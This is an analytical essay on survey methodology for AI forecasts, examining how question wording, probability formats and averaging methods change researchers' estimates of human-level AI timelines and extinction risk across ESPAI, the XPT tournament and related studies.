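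Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 to 93, a drop of about 35% in each case. This would make sense if wording multiplies the wait instead of adding a fixed number of years, which also fits the doubling between fixed probabilities and fixed years. The pattern doesn't hold between 2016 and 2022, when the wait for HLMI became shorter while the wait for FAOL became longer. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so sampling error may be part of the reason, but readers who relied on different questions would have reached opposite conclusions about whether researchers expected human-level AI sooner than before.

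## How question wording changes the risk estimates

Changing the wording shifts the forecast dates for human-level AI by decades, but ESPAI's median risk estimate has been 5% or 10% on every version of the risk question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace concludes that the typical researcher puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or something similar, and that the finding is "robust across question variants". This agreement is stronger evidence of robustness if the variants differ substantially.

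### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Each respondent to the 2023 questionnaire divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI and, at the end, got one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first version was about the probability that "future AI advances" cause this. The second used a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first but added "within the next 100 years".

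| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

At one point Grace and colleagues describe the last three shares as answers "greater than 10%". That must be a mistake, because the median answer to the loss-of-control question could not be 10% if 51% of people had answered above 10%.

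The medians change less than the opinions behind them because most people answer in round numbers. Between the first row and the third, the share answering 10% or more rises by 13 percentage points, but the median can only stay at 5% or move to 10%. On the general extinction question, the median would have been 10% if a little over 3% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%.

### A special case with a higher median

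Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause human extinction. A terrorist group could also use AI to design a virus, for instance. The probability of extinction from loss of control therefore cannot exceed the probability of extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general, the same as in 2022.

No researcher saw both questions, so we can compare only the answers of the two randomly assigned groups. If every researcher would give loss of control, the special case, a probability no higher than the general one, then the loss-of-control group's answers should be no higher at the median or any other percentile, apart from sampling error. A reversal that isn't due to sampling error would prove that some researchers' answers depend on the wording, but not which researchers or how many.

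The reversal may be due to chance. The shares answering 10% or more were 51% and 47%, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 2.4 points between groups of this size, so the four-point gap is suggestive at best. The difference was in the same direction in 2022, but only 149 and 162 people answered the two questions that year. Even equal answers would be a little odd, because people who take the danger of misuse seriously should put the general risk clearly above the risk from loss of control. In 2023, 73% of those asked said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

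Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events more likely than one of its parts. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break was. The second group gave the higher probability. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the combination easier to imagine. The phrase "inability to control" may likewise make extinction easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

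Tversky and Derek Koehler generalised the idea in 1994 as support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that each description brings a certain amount of supporting evidence to mind. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for the alternative, then:

judged probability of A = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Suppose "AI causes extinction" has a support of 1 and "AI does not cause extinction" has a support of 19. The judged probability of extinction is its share of the total support, 1/20, or 5%. If naming a mechanism doubles the support for extinction, the judged probability rises to 2/21, or nearly 10%, even though the event is now narrower. If listing other possible futures instead raises their support from 19 to 39, the judged probability of extinction falls to 1/40, or 2.5%.

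Support theory may also explain a larger discrepancy in ESPAI. The HLMI question covers any "extremely bad" outcome and assumes that HLMI exists, while the general extinction question covers fewer outcomes and doesn't make that assumption. If AI could only cause extinction after reaching HLMI, answers to the HLMI question should be higher. They were much lower, with a mean of 9% compared with 16.2% for the extinction question. Only 38% of respondents gave 10% or more on the HLMI question, compared with 47% on the extinction question. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. Support theory would predict it because the HLMI question lists four other outcomes, while the extinction question leaves respondents to think of the alternatives themselves.

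Other explanations are possible. Less capable AI might cause extinction without HLMI, and some respondents may not regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad if the machines in charge treat people well. Question order may also matter, since respondents reached the extinction question after thinking about AI for 15 minutes. AI Impacts could separate these explanations by giving a random group the extinction question with the alternatives listed.

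Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take an "existential-risk perspective" and that some make respondents assume HLMI. The assumption doesn't seem to inflate the figures, because the extinction questions leave it out and got higher answers. His broader objection is stronger, because under support theory, singling out one outcome and asking for its probability can raise the answer, and all three extinction questions do this.

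### Percentages and odds

All four ESPAI questions ask for a probability on a scale from 0 to 100. An experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT suggests that the scale can greatly affect people's estimates. The institute first asked 912 college graduates (largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams and the institute) for percentage estimates of several risks by 2100. In a follow-up, it showed them ten events with known odds, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

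| Median answer for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Question framing typically changes the estimated HLMI date by a factor of two. Here the answers differ by nearly six orders of magnitude, and a difference in who answered cannot explain the gap because the answers came from the same pool of people.

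The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. Asking people again may also have hinted that their first answers were too high. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the team removed the lowest examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest figure still on the list. Karger suggested that these people may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

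On the second reading, people have a rough feeling of "very unlikely" and look for a number that expresses it on whatever scale they are given. That could be 2% on a percentage scale, or 1 in 30 million next to the odds of becoming president. The ratio between the medians fits this reading. The risk from AI was 40% of the total risk when the graduates answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds, so their sense of how the risks compare barely changed, even though both estimates were far smaller in odds.

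The lower answers are not obviously better. If the chance of extinction from all causes were 1 in 15 million over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, and stayed at that rate, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, which is longer than complex animals have existed. Few people who worked this out would stand by the figure, even ignoring any danger from new technology.

Laypeople's answers can also vary widely when the wording stays the same. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys by Spencer Greenberg, each with more than 200 people from the same online platform. Their medians were 1% and 0.00001%, a factor of 100,000 apart. Greenberg offered eighteen answers, six of them below 1%. In an earlier study by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest answer was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Anyone who chose it because of the label would be recorded as answering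 1%.

### Whether the effect reaches AI researchers

Grace takes the XPT experiment seriously but doubts that it undermines ESPAI. Her first reply is that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1 and would be unlikely to write 5. This is convincing for anyone who has a number in mind and rounds it. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports a consistent pattern in an earlier survey of Americans about extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, so the low answers did not determine the median.

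The reply is weaker for people who have only a feeling of "very unlikely". Karger thinks that people giving low numbers often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, or perhaps even between 5% and 1 in a million. As an example of how loosely people use such figures, he recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, professed optimism about AI and then put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%. Someone who answers 5% may therefore mean that the risk is close to negligible.

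Grace also argues that the rest of the distribution makes no sense if 5% really means less than 1%, because nearly half the respondents to the general question answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them were also trying to enter tiny numbers. But even if they all meant exactly what they wrote, the median would fall below 1% if about 94% of those who answered below 10% meant less than 1%. The graduates' median could also have fallen because of the lower half of the group alone. ESPAI's mean, by contrast, would stay above 10% even if everyone who answered below 10% had meant zero, since it would fall from 16.2% by at most 5.3 points.

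She also notes that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, which is a fair reason not to treat a factor of 600,000 as a general law. Greenberg's results make a swing of that size less surprising, but they are not a replication because the wording was constant. A more important gap is that, when Karger spoke in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on domain experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training and knowledge of the subject may make them less susceptible. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than the graduates' would divide an estimate of 5% by 600, leaving less than 0.01%.

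Finally, Grace reasons that if examples of rare events made people abandon high estimates, people who think about AI risk for longer should encounter such examples and lower theirs. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject instead gave somewhat higher figures, but they may have thought about it because they were worried. Reading about AI risk for years also doesn't necessarily give people practice with odds of one in a million. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than almost anyone, and their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. That is well below ESPAI's figures but still about 100,000 times the graduates' 1 in 30 million.

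Experts' views seem more settled than those of the public. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change the forecasts of either the specialists or the superforecasters. People who improvise a number would probably be easier to persuade. But a person can hold a firm view about AI and still express it differently in percentages and in odds, so stability under argument does not show that question wording has no effect on experts' estimates.

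### What agreement between the versions tests

The three extinction questions use the same main phrase, and the HLMI question also gives human extinction as its example. All four use percentages. If percentages lead people to overstate small risks, all four medians are too high, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

Survey results agree less when the surveys are less similar. Zhang and colleagues, for example, got a median of 2% from reworded questions. The claim of at least 5% therefore holds for ESPAI's wordings, but not for every reasonable way of asking AI researchers about very bad outcomes.

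Grace's argument for the figure also relies on the answers being consistent with each other. She reasons that if the median researcher sees a 5% chance within 100 years, the chance over all time must be at least 5%. The logic is sound, but it applies equally to the loss-of-control question. A 10% chance of extinction through loss of control implies at least a 10% chance from AI in general, yet the people whom AI Impacts asked about AI in general gave a median of 5%. Readers can take 5% as a cautious summary of the four medians, but deriving it from how the questions relate logically leads to this conflict.

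A stronger test would vary the format. AI Impacts already assigns wordings at random, so it could ask some researchers for percentages and others for odds, and show examples to only some of each group. This would separate the effect of using odds from the effect of giving examples, which the XPT follow-up combined. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, an online discussion of the institute's plans, includes two further proposals. Respondents could first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. The survey could also show people what their answers imply and let them revise. For example, someone who gave 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general would see that they had rated one kind of AI risk as more likely than AI risk as a whole.

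None of this would show which format gives more accurate forecasts, because nobody can score an extinction forecast. But researchers can score answers about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning and falling fridges, which Karger mentioned. He told Rodriguez and Harris that in an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers at low probabilities. A method that fails for lightning would be hard to trust for rarer events, but even one that works might not work for AI, where people disagree about the causes as well as the numbers.

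### Different catastrophes and different deadlines

Some of the disagreement between published risk figures has nothing to do with psychology, because the questions describe different events.

| Outcome | Where it appears | Condition or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | XPT | By 2100, among other dates |
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | ESPAI's extinction questions | None, or within 100 years |
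| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | ESPAI's HLMI question | Assumes HLMI exists |
| Death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | XPT | By 2100, among other dates |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | Survey at Harvard | Assumes unimpeded AI development |

These outcomes differ in kind as well as severity. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would count as a catastrophe in the XPT, but it would not fit ESPAI's extinction questions if the survivors recovered. A future in which machines permanently rule a healthy human population might count in ESPAI but would be neither extinction nor catastrophe in the XPT.

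Changing the event in a question can change the estimate several-fold. In the XPT, experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the chance of 10% of humanity dying at 20%. Superforecasters put them at 1% and 9%. ESPAI has no such comparison for its 5% figure. Grace says it is unclear how much of that probability respondents assign to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the fraction is low, because several people wrote in about other dangers and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. A respondent who assigned only a fifth of their 5% to literal extinction would put extinction at 1%.

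News reports often omit this distinction. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reported a 5% chance that superhuman AI "will cause human extinction", which leaves out disempowerment and any other outcome respondents may have had in mind.

Estimates also depend on the conditions a question sets. A person who gives HLMI a 60% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, puts the overall risk through HLMI at 3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median estimate of 70% among 89 people who had just attended a talk on the dangers of superintelligence. Much of the difference from ESPAI's 5% must come from the audience and the talk, but the question was also limited to "unimpeded AI development", which excludes futures where governments intervene.

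Adding a deadline changes the ESPAI estimates surprisingly little. The phrase "within the next 100 years" lowered the share of respondents answering 10% or more from 47% to 41% and left the median at 5%. Respondents may believe that nearly all the danger falls within a century, which would make sense if they expect HLMI around 2047 and think humanity will be fairly safe if it survives the first few decades afterward. Or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

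The deadline made far more difference in a later Forecasting Research Institute project. It brought together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI risk and half sceptical, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, including AI causing the population to fall by half or more, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. The wider definition accounts for some of the sceptics' increase, but Karger attributes much of the disagreement to timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but the sceptics expected the danger to come later.

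## How the averaging method changes the result

The same answers can produce very different group forecasts, depending on how the organisers combine them. On ESPAI's general extinction question, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%.

### Three ways to average probabilities

The arithmetic mean divides the sum of the answers by their number, and the median is the middle answer. The geometric mean of odds takes a few more steps. The odds of an event are its probability, p, divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. To combine the answers of n people, multiply their odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

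O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p)

combined probability = O / (1 + O)

Suppose five researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2% and the median is 5%. The geometric mean of their odds is about 0.0358, which corresponds to a probability of 3.5%.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
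| Lowest answer changed to 0.001% | 13.2% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Highest answer changed to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |

The mean depends mostly on the high answers, and it hardly changes if someone makes an already tiny probability a hundred times smaller. The mean makes sense if one of the five researchers is right and nobody knows which, as the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. The researcher who answered 50% then has a one-in-five chance of being right, and that answer alone adds 10 percentage points to the mean. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if people give extreme answers only when they have strong evidence. The median uses only the order of the answers, so it suits a group whose extreme answers may be careless.

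One reader of the essay objected with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another reader replied that the outlier is sometimes the only person who has looked up the answer. The estimates are the same whether the outlier is mistaken or informed, so choosing between the methods requires knowledge of the people and the subject.

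The geometric mean of odds is especially questionable for extinction risk because it is very sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.001%, and the XPT experiment with percentages and odds suggests that many people cannot express that difference reliably. A single answer of 0% would also bring the result down to zero, however many other people answered.

Another advantage of the mean is that it keeps probabilities consistent with one another. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The mean gives each event 33.3%, for a total of 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, and the median gives each 25%, for a total of 75%. ESPAI's published medians have this problem. Academics' median probabilities for the five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good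 to extremely bad, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. These also add up to 75%, although each respondent's answers had to total 100%. The 5% for extremely bad outcomes is therefore not part of a complete forecast, unlike the 9% mean for all respondents.

### From three answers to one curve

Forecasts of dates need more processing, because AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three points and then takes the mean of the curves. Before fitting the curves in 2023, Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. They removed another 117 whose probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere and had probably tried to divide 100% among the three dates. Together with incomplete and non-numerical answers, these exclusions came to about 7.6% of the 17,793 answers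 about dates. For each remaining answer, the team chose the gamma curve that minimised the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the respondent's.

Some people wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, and the team entered these answers as 100,000,000 years. The exact figure doesn't matter when the team averages the curves, because someone who expects HLMI in 100 million years and someone who expects it in a billion years both give it practically no chance by 2047.

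The figure would matter a lot if the team averaged years instead of probabilities. In Adamczewski's tables, people who estimated when full automation of labor would become 50% likely gave a median of 70 years and a mean of 784,000 years. Fewer than 1% of them answering "never" could produce such a mean.

A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski compared the fitted curves with the original answers and found that most fits were acceptable but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve matched two of the points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely, which reduced the chance of it taking longer from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

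Adamczewski traces this to squaring the gaps. A five-percentage-point gap counts the same everywhere on the scale, but moving from 50% to 55% raises the odds from 1 to about 1.2, while moving from 90% to 95% raises them from 9 to 19. He recommends using the log loss instead, which grows quickly when a curve gives a probability near 100% to something the respondent doubted. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly.

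Neither change made much difference to the group's forecast. Adamczewski ran many variations and none had a dramatic effect, which surprised him because the poor fits had followed a pattern. This is probably because the acceptable fits outnumber the poor ones. The choice of curve matters when studying individual respondents, but it is not a good reason to doubt the 2047 date.

### Separating the method from the mix of questions

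Adamczewski's preferred analysis makes two larger changes. It takes the median of the curves at each year instead of the mean, and it gives the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight in a single forecast.

| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves (published method) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves (published method) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
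| HLMI and FAOL combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

In the FAOL row, Adamczewski's own calculation with the published method puts the 50% date six years before the 2116 date that Grace and colleagues report.

Nearly all of the table's 26-year shift in the date for human-level AI, from 2047 to 2073, comes from adding the FAOL answers, which is a decision about what to forecast rather than a statistical improvement. Adamczewski notes that his method and the published one give very similar 50% dates when each question is taken separately.

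Using the median makes the group look more certain both that the event won't come soon and that it will come eventually. By 2048, the published HLMI curve is slightly above 50% and the FAOL curve slightly below 20%, so their mean is about 35%, while Adamczewski's combined curve is only at 20%. By 2103, the HLMI curve is still below 80% and the FAOL curve below 50%, so their mean is below 65%, while his combined curve has reached 80%.

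Suppose five respondents give probabilities of 0%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 80% that AI will reach a milestone by an early year. The mean is 23% and the median is 5%. For a later year they answer 10%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100%, so the mean is 73% and the median is 95%. Extreme answers pull the mean towards them, but the median doesn't depend on how extreme they are. Adamczewski found this pattern, with the mean above the median in early years and below it in later ones, for HLMI, FAOL and all four specific occupations.

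The median describes a typical respondent's beliefs well. As a forecast, it is probably too confident, because it leaves out most of the disagreement between respondents, and that disagreement is a reason for doubt. If researchers also share errors, even the mean of their curves is probably too narrow. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

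Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds, because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that they alone would determine the result. He tried replacing extreme values with milder ones before combining them. The result roughly matched the published mean when he treated every probability below 10% as 10% and every probability above 90% as 90%. The published method therefore gives respondents' near-certainty very little influence. He finds this hard to justify, since the survey asks people for the dates at which they would be 10% and 90% confident.

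### When the average describes almost nobody

A single figure is a poor summary of a group that has split in two. For 2040 and 2060, Adamczewski found that a large majority of the FAOL curves gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the curves formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Few respondents are undecided about such a year, though a mean of about 50% may suggest that many are. The HLMI answers are less extreme and less clearly split.

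The median has a different weakness in a divided group. Suppose 55 out of 100 people give 2% and the other 45 give 98%. The median is 2% and the mean is 45%. If ten people switch from 2% to 98%, the median jumps to 98% while the mean rises only to 55%. When the camps are nearly equal in size, a slightly different sample could reverse the median forecast.

Some of the split may come from the questionnaire. The fixed-years group gave probabilities of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years, so none of its answers went beyond 2073, and its fitted curves are extrapolations after that. Someone who answered 0%, 0% and 10% has said almost nothing about 2100, but the fitted curve still gives a probability for that year. The published 50% date for FAOL, 2116, is 43 years after the last year this half of the respondents were asked about. For HLMI the last year was 2063, so the 50% date of 2047 is within the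 range of the answers but the 80% date of 2110 is not.

Adamczewski recommends showing the range of opinion alongside the average. In his combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave full automation a 1% to 60% chance by 2048 and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103. The shaded band on the published graphs is far narrower because it shows only how much the average would vary from one sample of researchers to another. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

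### Moving the average away from 50%

All three methods produce a result between the lowest and highest answers, but the best forecast sometimes lies outside that range. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, explain this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two people estimate the chance that it has two heads. Each sees one toss land heads, which is twice as likely with the two-headed coin. The odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, so both correctly answer 2/3.

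If both people watched the same toss, 2/3 is also the best group forecast. If they watched different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the best forecast is 4/5. Every ordinary average gives 2/3 in both cases, and the two answers alone don't show which case applies.

Extremizing means moving an average away from 50%, usually by raising the combined odds to a power greater than one. In the coin example, squaring the odds of 2 gives the correct odds of 4 if the two people saw different tosses, but it makes the forecast overconfident if they saw the same toss.

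*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two explanations for why averages tend to be too moderate. The first is that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. If the evidence supports 2%, a careless person can answer 20 points too high but at most 2 points too low, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median doesn't have this problem, which may partly explain why ESPAI's mean for extinction is three times its median. The second explanation applies to the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. People who know they have seen only part of the evidence sensibly stay closer to 50%, but the group has seen more than any one of them, so its forecast should be further from 50%.

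Extremizing has worked in practice. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), a one-parameter formula of this kind beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested their own model on 44 superforecasters and 123 events, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

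| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Same forecast every time, equal to the share of events that happened | 0.152 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.132 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.128 |
| Model that allows for overlapping information | 0.123 |

The choice of averaging method made a modest difference on questions that were soon resolved, such as whether France would withdraw troops from Mali by a certain date. The results are little help in deciding how to combine estimates of 0.1% and 10% for the probability of extinction.

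In the same model, the right amount of extremizing depends on how much information people share. If λ is the share of one person's information that any other person also has, it depends on the quantity

N / [1 + (N − 1)λ]

This is the formula for the effective number of judges, with shared information in place of error correlation. If everyone has the same information, λ is 1, the quantity is 1, and the average needs no adjustment. Suppose thousands of people give an average of 5%, and each has a fifth of all the relevant information. The model adjusts the average to about 3% if any two people share nine-tenths of what they know, and to about 0.007% if they share half. We can't tell which figure applies to a survey without measuring the overlap.

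The model also starts from a prior probability, the chance assigned before anyone has seen evidence, of 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that extremizing should, strictly, move an average away from the prior, which need not be 50%. For rare events, this can mean raising a low average instead of lowering it. Suppose two people with separate evidence both answer 5%. If they started from 50%, their combined evidence supports about 0.3%. If they started from 1%, both found reasons to raise the estimate, and together these support about 22%. There is no agreed prior for extinction caused by AI, so it isn't clear whether extremizing should raise or lower ESPAI's 5%.

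This problem affects the dates less if one accepts 50% as the starting point. Extremizing then doesn't change the 2047 date, because odds of 1 stay at 1 when raised to any power, but it moves the 20% and 80% dates closer together.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar expect a group to need more extremizing if it is large, expert and diverse, and less if its members share resources or the problem is hard. ESPAI's respondents are numerous and expert, but they read much of the same research and the question is very hard. In the researchers' model, slight extremizing is still more likely to help than to harm whenever people have different amounts of information. But the model assumes that each forecaster is calibrated, so that events they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time. If a question's wording leads everyone to answer 80% when the evidence supports only 50%, squaring the odds worsens the shared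 error by raising the forecast to 94%.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses forecasts from four years of geopolitical tournaments to divide the gains in accuracy from aggregation into less bias, less noise and better use of information. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and used more of what the forecasters knew. The statistical methods rely partly on the fact that extreme disagreement is possible only if some judgments are noisy. ESPAI's respondents disagree enormously and share much of their evidence, so a plain average probably suits them better than a strongly extremized one.

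### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Another method is meant to find the well-informed minority by asking each person a second question. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted.

Suppose 60% of a group think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 40% know that it isn't. Those who are wrong expect nearly everyone to agree, while the others expect many people to say yes because they know the mistake is common. If the group predicts, on average, that 75% will say yes, then "no" gets 40% of the votes instead of the expected 25%. Prelec's method selects the answer that gets more votes than predicted, so it correctly selects "no". According to MIT, where Prelec works, the method made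 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

AI Impacts cannot apply this method to its existing data because the method needs a predicted share of respondents for each answer. In the closest question, from the 2023 edition, 671 people said how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Their answers don't show whether they thought their colleagues' dates were too early or too late.

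A future edition of the survey could easily ask whether HLMI will arrive before 2040 and what percentage of respondents will say yes. If staff at AI companies know about unreleased systems that make early dates more likely, they might say yes while expecting most academics to say no, and "yes" would then be surprisingly popular. However, this method would only select one of the two answers, not produce a probability or a date.

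The method also relies on some respondents having better evidence than the rest. This is true of questions about state capitals, because some people know the answer. When respondents forecast the arrival of HLMI, a minority may have better evidence about the next few years, but nobody has seen the decades after that. A surprisingly popular answer could also come from a group that is confident, aware of being in the minority, and wrong. On extinction, people who have studied the arguments for concern may well expect their colleagues to be less worried, and sceptics who think the fear is a fashion may expect their colleagues to be more worried. Both groups would make their own answer look surprisingly popular, whether or not they knew more than others.

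## Surveys compared with forecasting tournaments and panels

Any average depends on the answers people gave, and ESPAI's respondents answered in minutes, with no reward for accuracy and nobody to argue against them. The Forecasting Research Institute changed these conditions in two projects. In the XPT, forecasters worked for months, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. In LEAP, a standing panel answers new questions every month.

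### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally. The institute advertised through research organisations, university departments, companies, blogs and Twitter, then chose the applicants with the most expertise. About 42% of the experts had been to an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

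Participants made their own forecasts, then revised them over several stages of teamwork. Superforecasters and experts debated one another only in the later stages. Each team wrote up the main arguments behind its forecasts, and the institute gave prizes for good write-ups. It also rewarded accuracy, but used a substitute measure for dates after 2030 because participants could not wait until as late as 2100 to be paid.

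Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
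| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The extinction figures come from 88 superforecasters but only 29 AI experts, so the experts' median is much less certain. With 29 people, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 9th-lowest answer to the 21st. With 88, it runs from about the 35th to the 54th, a much smaller share of the group. Neither interval accounts for errors that a whole group shares.

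The AI experts' 3% is not far from ESPAI's 5%, given that ESPAI's question also counts permanent disempowerment. AI specialists therefore don't seem to reach a very different number after months of work and debate. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about an eighth of the experts' figure.

Even if the superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive later than the experts did, that explains only a small part of the gap between their estimates of extinction risk. After the tournament, the institute ran a survey that asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI to 1% on this assumption, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. The comparison is rough because the follow-up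 question defined extinction less precisely and did not specify that AI caused it.

The superforecasters still considered AI a danger, despite their low figures. They thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differed eightfold.

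### Why the debate changed so little

Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. In theory, people who start from the same assumptions, reason correctly and learn each other's conclusions should end up agreeing. Karger and colleagues say that the continued disagreement would be puzzling if the participants had reasoned this way, but is less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions that won't be settled soon enough for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. Strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

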